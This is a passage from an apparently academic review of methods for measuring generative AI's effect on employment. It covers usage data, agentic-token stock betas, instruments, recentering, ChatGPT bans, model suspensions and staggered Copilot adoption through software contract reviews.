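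The survey also suggests that platform usage data don't necessarily track adoption better than capability scores, which are assigned without observing any use. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 across occupations between the survey's adoption rates and the main version of Eloundou and colleagues' capability score. Yin and Ogut compared platform measures with earlier waves of the survey and found no correlation above 0.41. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the platform measures include raw conversation shares, which depend on an occupation's size.

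The survey also has weaknesses. Its respondents come from an online panel, which is not a random sample, though their answers on employment and earnings resemble official statistics. It covers only ten activities per occupation, and respondents may not notice AI built into other software. It is also more recent than the Claude and Copilot data, so some of the disagreement may reflect changes in use. Grouping the 332 activities into 37 raises the survey's correlation with the ChatGPT and Claude data to 0.54, but its correlation with the Copilot data is still only 0.21.

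The survey can record only AI that workers use themselves, which is its most important gap for studying displacement. About 30 percent of customer service representatives and 27 percent of data entry keyers say they use generative AI at work. The rate for customer service representatives is half what their capability score predicts. Yet both occupations rank near the top of observed exposure, which includes requests from companies' software. A survey of workers would miss those requests, although they are the kind of use most likely to replace workers.

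## Sources of variation that could make usage data credible

Most of the studies so far use AI usage to measure exposure, so usage serves as the share. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the shift instead. The shift is the weekly growth in work that AI agents do, and the paper estimates each company's exposure to it from the stock market.

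### Agent use and stock returns

The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI traffic. Traffic is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Borri and colleagues count tokens as agentic if the model's response ends by calling a software tool, for example to run code or edit a file. Agentic tokens rose from 8.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

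For each listed company, they run a regression over 26 weeks:

r_iτ = a_i + b_i F_τ + m_i r_mτ + e_iτ

Here r_iτ is the return on company i's stock in week τ, r_mτ is the return on the whole market, and F_τ is the growth in agentic tokens. The coefficient b_i, the agentic beta, measures how much higher the stock's return is in weeks when agent use grows faster. If b_i is 0.02, the return is about 0.7 percentage points higher in a week when agent use grows 36 percentage points (one standard deviation) faster. The beta serves as the company's share.

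Borri and colleagues matched the betas with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 companies. A beta one standard deviation higher predicts 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months. They also estimated betas just before the release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. Over the six months after the release, postings grew 4.73 percent less for each standard deviation of beta, or 3.28 percent less when they compared postings for the same occupation. The effect is concentrated in non-senior jobs, which fits the payroll evidence on young workers. Companies with higher betas also mentioned AI agents more often in later securities filings, so the betas seem to contain information about agents.

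The main weakness is having only one series. An argument from random shifts needs many unrelated shifts, as Borusyak and colleagues showed, but here every company's beta comes from the same 26 weeks. Over 26 weeks, two unrelated series typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. If agent use happened to grow fastest in weeks with good news about trade, the betas would partly measure sensitivity to trade policy.

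This concern is realistic because the 26-week window before the Claude Code release began on March 31, 2025, two days before the United States announced sweeping tariffs. The agentic share of OpenRouter's traffic also doubled to 15.4 percent in May and fell back to 8.5 percent in June, perhaps because of a few large customers, so investors may not have been reacting to the agentic share. One check would be to shuffle the 26 weekly growth figures repeatedly, estimate new betas each time, and count how often job postings still appear to respond.

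The event study also has only one date. Borri and colleagues found no significant relationship between the betas and postings in any month from January 2024 until the release, which supports the parallel trends assumption. But the federal government shut down two days after the release, and the shutdown or other events in the following months could have affected high-beta companies differently from low-beta ones.

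Using betas from before the release keeps later stock returns out of the exposure measure, but not investors' expectations. Suppose investors expect companies with heavy debt to hire less in 2026. If these companies' stocks rise most when optimism about technology makes borrowing easier, and agent use grows in the same weeks, their betas will be high. If investors are right, these companies' job postings will fall even if agents have done none of the work.

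Several results fit poorly with the idea that AI is displacing workers. Postings did not fall significantly more in occupations with high exposure scores, whether Borri and colleagues used Eloundou and colleagues' score, Anthropic's or one based on patents. The decline in postings was largest at health companies, at 6.71 percent, and close to zero in high technology and telecommunications, even though coding accounts for a third of the tokens in a later sample of OpenRouter requests. A company that loses customers to AI will tend to have a negative beta, so the regression counts it among the least exposed, even if it is cutting jobs because of AI.

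### Usage abroad or on another platform

Researchers could use foreign usage as an instrument for American usage, as the China study did with imports. American usage may reflect staffing cuts that American employers made for other reasons, but usage in Germany should not. In a regional study, growth in foreign usage by occupation could provide hundreds of shifts.

This works only if foreign usage has no other connection to American employment. Let E be an occupation's true exposure and Y its employment growth, with Y = βE + ε. Suppose American usage is P = E + s + v and foreign usage is Q = E + s + w. Here s is a skew that both user bases share, such as programmers' fondness for new software, while v and w are specific to each country. If v and w are unrelated to everything else, and E is unrelated to s and ε, the instrumental variable estimate approaches

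Cov(Y, Q) / Cov(P, Q) = (β Var(E) + Cov(s, ε)) / (Var(E) + Var(s))

The instrument removes the country-specific part v, as intended, but leaves s. Suppose AI has no effect, so β is 0, and a slump in software hiring makes Cov(s, ε) equal to −0.5. If Var(E) is 1 and Var(s) and Var(v) are both 0.5, an ordinary regression on American usage gives −0.5 / 2 = −0.25. The instrument gives −0.5 / 1.5 ≈ −0.33, a larger false effect.

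The slump could easily be international, since central banks in most rich countries raised interest rates in 2022. Another platform's usage has the same problem if programmers dominate both platforms. Platforms with very different users are less prone to this problem, but their usage may be so weakly correlated, as Bick and colleagues found, that the estimate would be very imprecise.

### Capability scores as an instrument

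Eloundou and colleagues' capability ratings date from 2023, so unlike usage data, they can't reflect later changes in employment. Borri and colleagues used Anthropic's observed exposure only as a retrospective benchmark because it includes usage from after the September release. Researchers could use the 2023 ratings to predict Claude usage, then relate only the predicted part of that usage to employment.

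The instrument must then affect jobs only through the usage in the regression. But people who can use Claude for a task can usually also use ChatGPT or Copilot. Suppose one more point of capability raises Claude use by 0.2 points and use of other AI products by 0.6 points, and this added use lowers employment by 0.4 points. Dividing the employment change by the increase in Claude use alone gives an effect of −2 per point of use. Dividing it by the increase in all AI use gives −0.5, a quarter as large.

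A measure of total AI use would solve that problem, but capability could still be related to employment through education, remote work or employers' expectations of what AI will do later. Another problem is that the formula for observed exposure sets coverage to zero for tasks with low capability ratings, so part of the score's correlation with the instrument is built in and is not evidence of how well capability predicts use.

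Neither type of instrument gives a before/after comparison more than its single shift.

### Combining several measures into bounds

*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) combines several scores instead of choosing one. It uses the American Community Survey, as did the same researchers' comparison of ten exposure measures. Across its six measures, the largest employment estimate is eleven times the smallest, and one estimate has the opposite sign.

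The basic idea is easiest to see when each score is a straight-line function of true exposure plus noise. Divide the scores into two groups and average each group:

M₁ = c₁E + U₁ and M₂ = c₂E + U₂

The loadings c₁ and c₂ are unknown. If the variance of E is 1 and the noise terms are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then Cov(Y, M₁) = βc₁, Cov(Y, M₂) = βc₂ and Cov(M₁, M₂) = c₁c₂. Therefore

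β² = Cov(Y, M₁) × Cov(Y, M₂) / Cov(M₁, M₂)

The loadings cancel, and the covariances with Y give the sign of β. For example, if β is −0.2, c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 0.5, the three covariances are −0.4, −0.1 and 1. Then β² is 0.04, and taking the negative root recovers −0.2.

Real scores probably have a curved relationship to exposure. A score might rise quickly among lightly exposed occupations and hardly at all among heavily exposed ones. Ogut and Yin allow for this by limiting how much each score's relationship to exposure can curve, relative to its slope. This gives a range of possible values for β. With at least four scores, they can estimate the limit from the data. They dropped the patent-based score, which seemed to measure something else, and obtained a central estimate of −0.239 from the other five. The range extends 1.23 percent to either side, from about −0.242 to −0.236.

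The range is this narrow because it covers only uncertainty about curvature. Sampling error is larger. The range also assumes that errors are unrelated across scores, which is doubtful when most of the scores rely on similar language models reading the same O*NET descriptions. If they all overrate tasks that sound like office work, both groups share the error and it doesn't cancel. A decline in office jobs for other reasons would then bias the central estimate, and the range could stay just as narrow. Tests also reject parallel trends in these data, and Ogut and Yin do not interpret their estimate as a causal effect of AI.

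### Recentering

Even if AI companies released their products in random order, cities with more office workers would usually be more exposed. *Nonrandom Exposure to Exogenous Shocks* (Borusyak and Hull 2023) proposes a general solution to this problem. An earlier version, *Non-Random Exposure to Exogenous Shocks* (Borusyak and Hull 2021), explains it using a program that gives deworming medicine to randomly chosen students. Students with more neighbors tend to have more treated neighbors, but they may also live in cities, where schools may differ. If each student has a 30 percent chance of treatment, a student with ten neighbors can expect three of them to be treated. Comparing students who have more treated neighbors than expected with those who have fewer than expected removes this bias.

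Researchers can do the same for any exposure formula. They simulate the shifts that could have occurred, calculate each city's exposure under each simulation, and average the results to get the city's expected exposure. They subtract this from its actual exposure and use the difference, called recentered exposure, as an instrument for actual exposure.

Suppose a company plans to release AI features for coding, bookkeeping and customer service, one each in January, May and September, and draws the order at random. A city's exposure is the percentage of its workers whose feature is available, averaged over the year, so a January release counts fully, a May release counts two-thirds and a September release one-third. The order drawn is bookkeeping, coding, customer service. In City D, 9% of workers are in bookkeeping, 18% in coding and 18% in customer service, so its exposure is 9 + 18 × 2/3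 + 18 × 1/3 = 27%.

Each feature has an average weight of two-thirds across the six possible orders, so expected exposure is two-thirds of the city's total share of workers in the three occupations.

| City | Coding workers (%) | Bookkeepers (%) | Service workers (%) | Exposure | Expected exposure | Recentered exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 18 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 30 | −3 |
| E | 6 | 21 | 3 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
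| F | 0 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 10 | −3 |

City D has the highest exposure, but its exposure is lower than expected because its many service workers had to wait until September. Suppose that AI has no effect and that higher interest rates slow growth in cities with a lot of office work. Employment grows by 1.0 percent in D, 1.5 percent in E and 2.0 percent in F. An ordinary regression of growth on exposure gives a slope of −0.04, so the 20-point gap in exposure between D and F would appear to lower growth by about 0.8 percentage points. With recentered exposure as the instrument, the estimate is zero, because D and F have the same recentered exposure and their average growth equals E's.

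The covariance between growth and recentered exposure is exactly zero partly by luck. It would have been negative if the company had released coding first and positive if it had released coding last. It averages zero over all six possible release orders of the three features, but six orders are too few for a useful test. A real study would need dozens of features, or many groups of customers that received them at different times.

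A more serious problem is that companies don't choose the release order at random. They may release coding tools first because these work best or because programmers ask for them. If everyone knew coding would come first, coding workers' expected exposure would be higher than the simulation assumes, and part of the bias would remain. *Design-Based Identification with Formula Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2023) explains that for a linear formula like this one, researchers need to know only the average value of each shift, not the probability of every possible order. Researchers could also swap release dates only among similar features, such as two tools for accountants, that were about equally likely to come out in either order.

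In *What's the Magic Formula Instrument?*, Sheng and Torgovitsky (2026) show how much a wrong assumption about how shifts were assigned can change an estimate. They reanalyzed Borusyak and Hull's study of high-speed rail in China, in which regions with better rail connections gained more jobs. The ordinary estimate was 0.232, and recentering reduced it to 0.084, which was not statistically significant. Borusyak and Hull had given each of 1,999 simulated rail networks the same probability. When Sheng and Torgovitsky let each probability be up to five times higher or lower, the recentered estimate ranged from about −0.10 to 0.23. Borusyak and Hull's recommended test of the assumed probabilities didn't reject any of these alternatives. Sheng and Torgovitsky are less worried about studies in which a known procedure assigned the shifts at random.

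### Bans, suspensions and outages

Governments have occasionally cut off access to AI suddenly, for reasons unrelated to hiring. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. The sample covers more than 36,000 people over four workdays before the ban and four after it.

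The ban had no significant effect on whether Italian users produced anything on a given day. Among users with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, the probability of doing so rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23 percent, though the increase is only marginally significant. They suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version that this study replaced, emphasized a 50 percent fall in software releases over the first two workdays among users affiliated with an organization. The change of emphasis suggests that the findings depend a good deal on the outcome examined.

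The standard errors may also be too small because they treat users as independent, even though only one country lost access. The ban did not remove AI completely, since GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy and searches for software that disguises a user's location jumped. If losing all AI would cut a user's output by 20 percent but only one user in ten failed to find a substitute, total output would fall by 2 percent.

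Substitution was even easier in June 2026, when a US export control directive suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5. The model appeared in 82.3 percent of their proposed code changes before the suspension and 0.9 percent during it, when another Claude model, Opus 4.8, appeared in most of them. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. That share had little room to rise, because more than 90 percent of changes were accepted anyway and developers nearly always accepted their own. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show what happens when developers lose AI altogether.

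Outages are more frequent than bans but less random. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that disruptions to Claude clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models. Usage is then unusually high just before an outage, so comparing output during an outage with output just before it could exaggerate what people lose. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* uses the global ChatGPT outage of December 2024 to study how people rely on AI, but its evidence is Reddit posts. Outages might help researchers learn which tasks people can't do without AI, and so improve exposure scores, but they are too short to affect employment.

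### Staggered access through software contracts

Access that reaches firms at different times can last long enough to affect hiring, but many such rollouts have the selection problem that bans avoid. In the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers completed about 12 percent more code changes once they started using AI, but they chose when to start. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Microsoft engineers who adopted new coding agents in January 2026 with engineers who never used them. During GitHub Copilot's restricted preview in 2021, according to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), access went to Microsoft and GitHub employees and to maintainers of popular projects who had volunteered.

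*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses a better source of variation, the timing of firms' software contract reviews. It studies 5,414 firms that already paid GitHub to manage their code before the business version of Copilot appeared in January 2023. These firms employ 38 percent of American programmers. A large firm can't easily buy new software between contract reviews, because its lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers all have to approve it. The firms had fixed their review schedules before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to later hiring plans.

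One year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower. Among firms that adopted because of the review, quarterly technical hiring fell by an estimated 29 percent, which for the average firm would mean about 39 hires per quarter instead of 55. Departures did not increase, and total technical employment did not measurably change. The decline in hiring was concentrated in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady.

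This is stronger evidence of displacement than the before/after comparisons, because firms reached their reviews at many different dates, and a bad month for programmers affects reviewed and unreviewed firms alike. The remaining assumption is that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. A firm might also reconsider its engineering budget during a review, but reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of nontechnical workers such as accountants.

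Raymond and Dillon estimate that at least half of the decline in technical hiring after 2022 came from conditions that affected the whole occupation. Exposure studies that simply compare programmers with less exposed workers would attribute that part to AI as well. As in the Ramp data, early adopters had already been hiring more than other firms.

The design covers only established firms that already used GitHub, and the 29 percent figure applies only to those that adopted because of a review. The comparison group shrinks as more firms reach their reviews, so later effects are harder to estimate. Programmers whom these firms didn't hire may also have found work elsewhere.

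### What AI companies could release

Copilot is a single product for one kind of work. AI companies hold the data to repeat this study for clerks, analysts and customer service workers, but they now publish mostly anonymous usage data by task. Three additions to the published data would help most.

The first source is an early baseline. Anthropic's first usage sample dates from December 2024, although Claude and ChatGPT had users by early 2023. If Anthropic and OpenAI still have conversations from early 2023, they could classify them with current methods and publish usage by occupation. Like the 1980 shares in Card's immigration study, these figures would predate most of the changes under study. They would still overrepresent programmers, and they could not correct for a slump in software hiring that had already begun.

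Researchers also need counts of people who don't use AI. If 200 people at a firm use Claude, they could be the whole staff or 1 percent of it. AI companies know how many licenses a business customer has bought and how many people use them, and the customer's payroll shows how many people work there. Researchers should use the payroll figure from before adoption, because displacing workers who don't use AI would raise the measured rate of use. If a firm has 1,000 clerks, of whom 200 use AI, and dismisses 400 who don't, the rate rises from 20 to 33 percent although nobody has started using AI.

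Linking usage data to firms would be the most valuable addition. Raymond and Dillon could match GitHub's records with employment data from Revelio Labs because they knew which firms were customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could give a statistical agency confidential lists of business customers, with each one's monthly usage, split between delegation and assistance, and dates of contract reviews. The agency could match these lists with payroll records and let researchers see only results for groups of firms. The lists should include usage through companies' own software as well as through chatbots.

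AI companies could also create the variation themselves. They often introduce features gradually, and if they chose the first business customers by lottery and published the rules, researchers would know the probabilities that recentering requires. As a rough calculation, suppose half of G firms get early access and hiring growth has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across firms. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then 100 / √G. The lottery would need about 1,400 firms to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a decline of 7.6 points, because the decline has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If early access raised adoption by 10 percentage points instead of 20, the expected decline would be half as large and the lottery would need about 5,400 firms, roughly as many as Raymond and Dillon studied.
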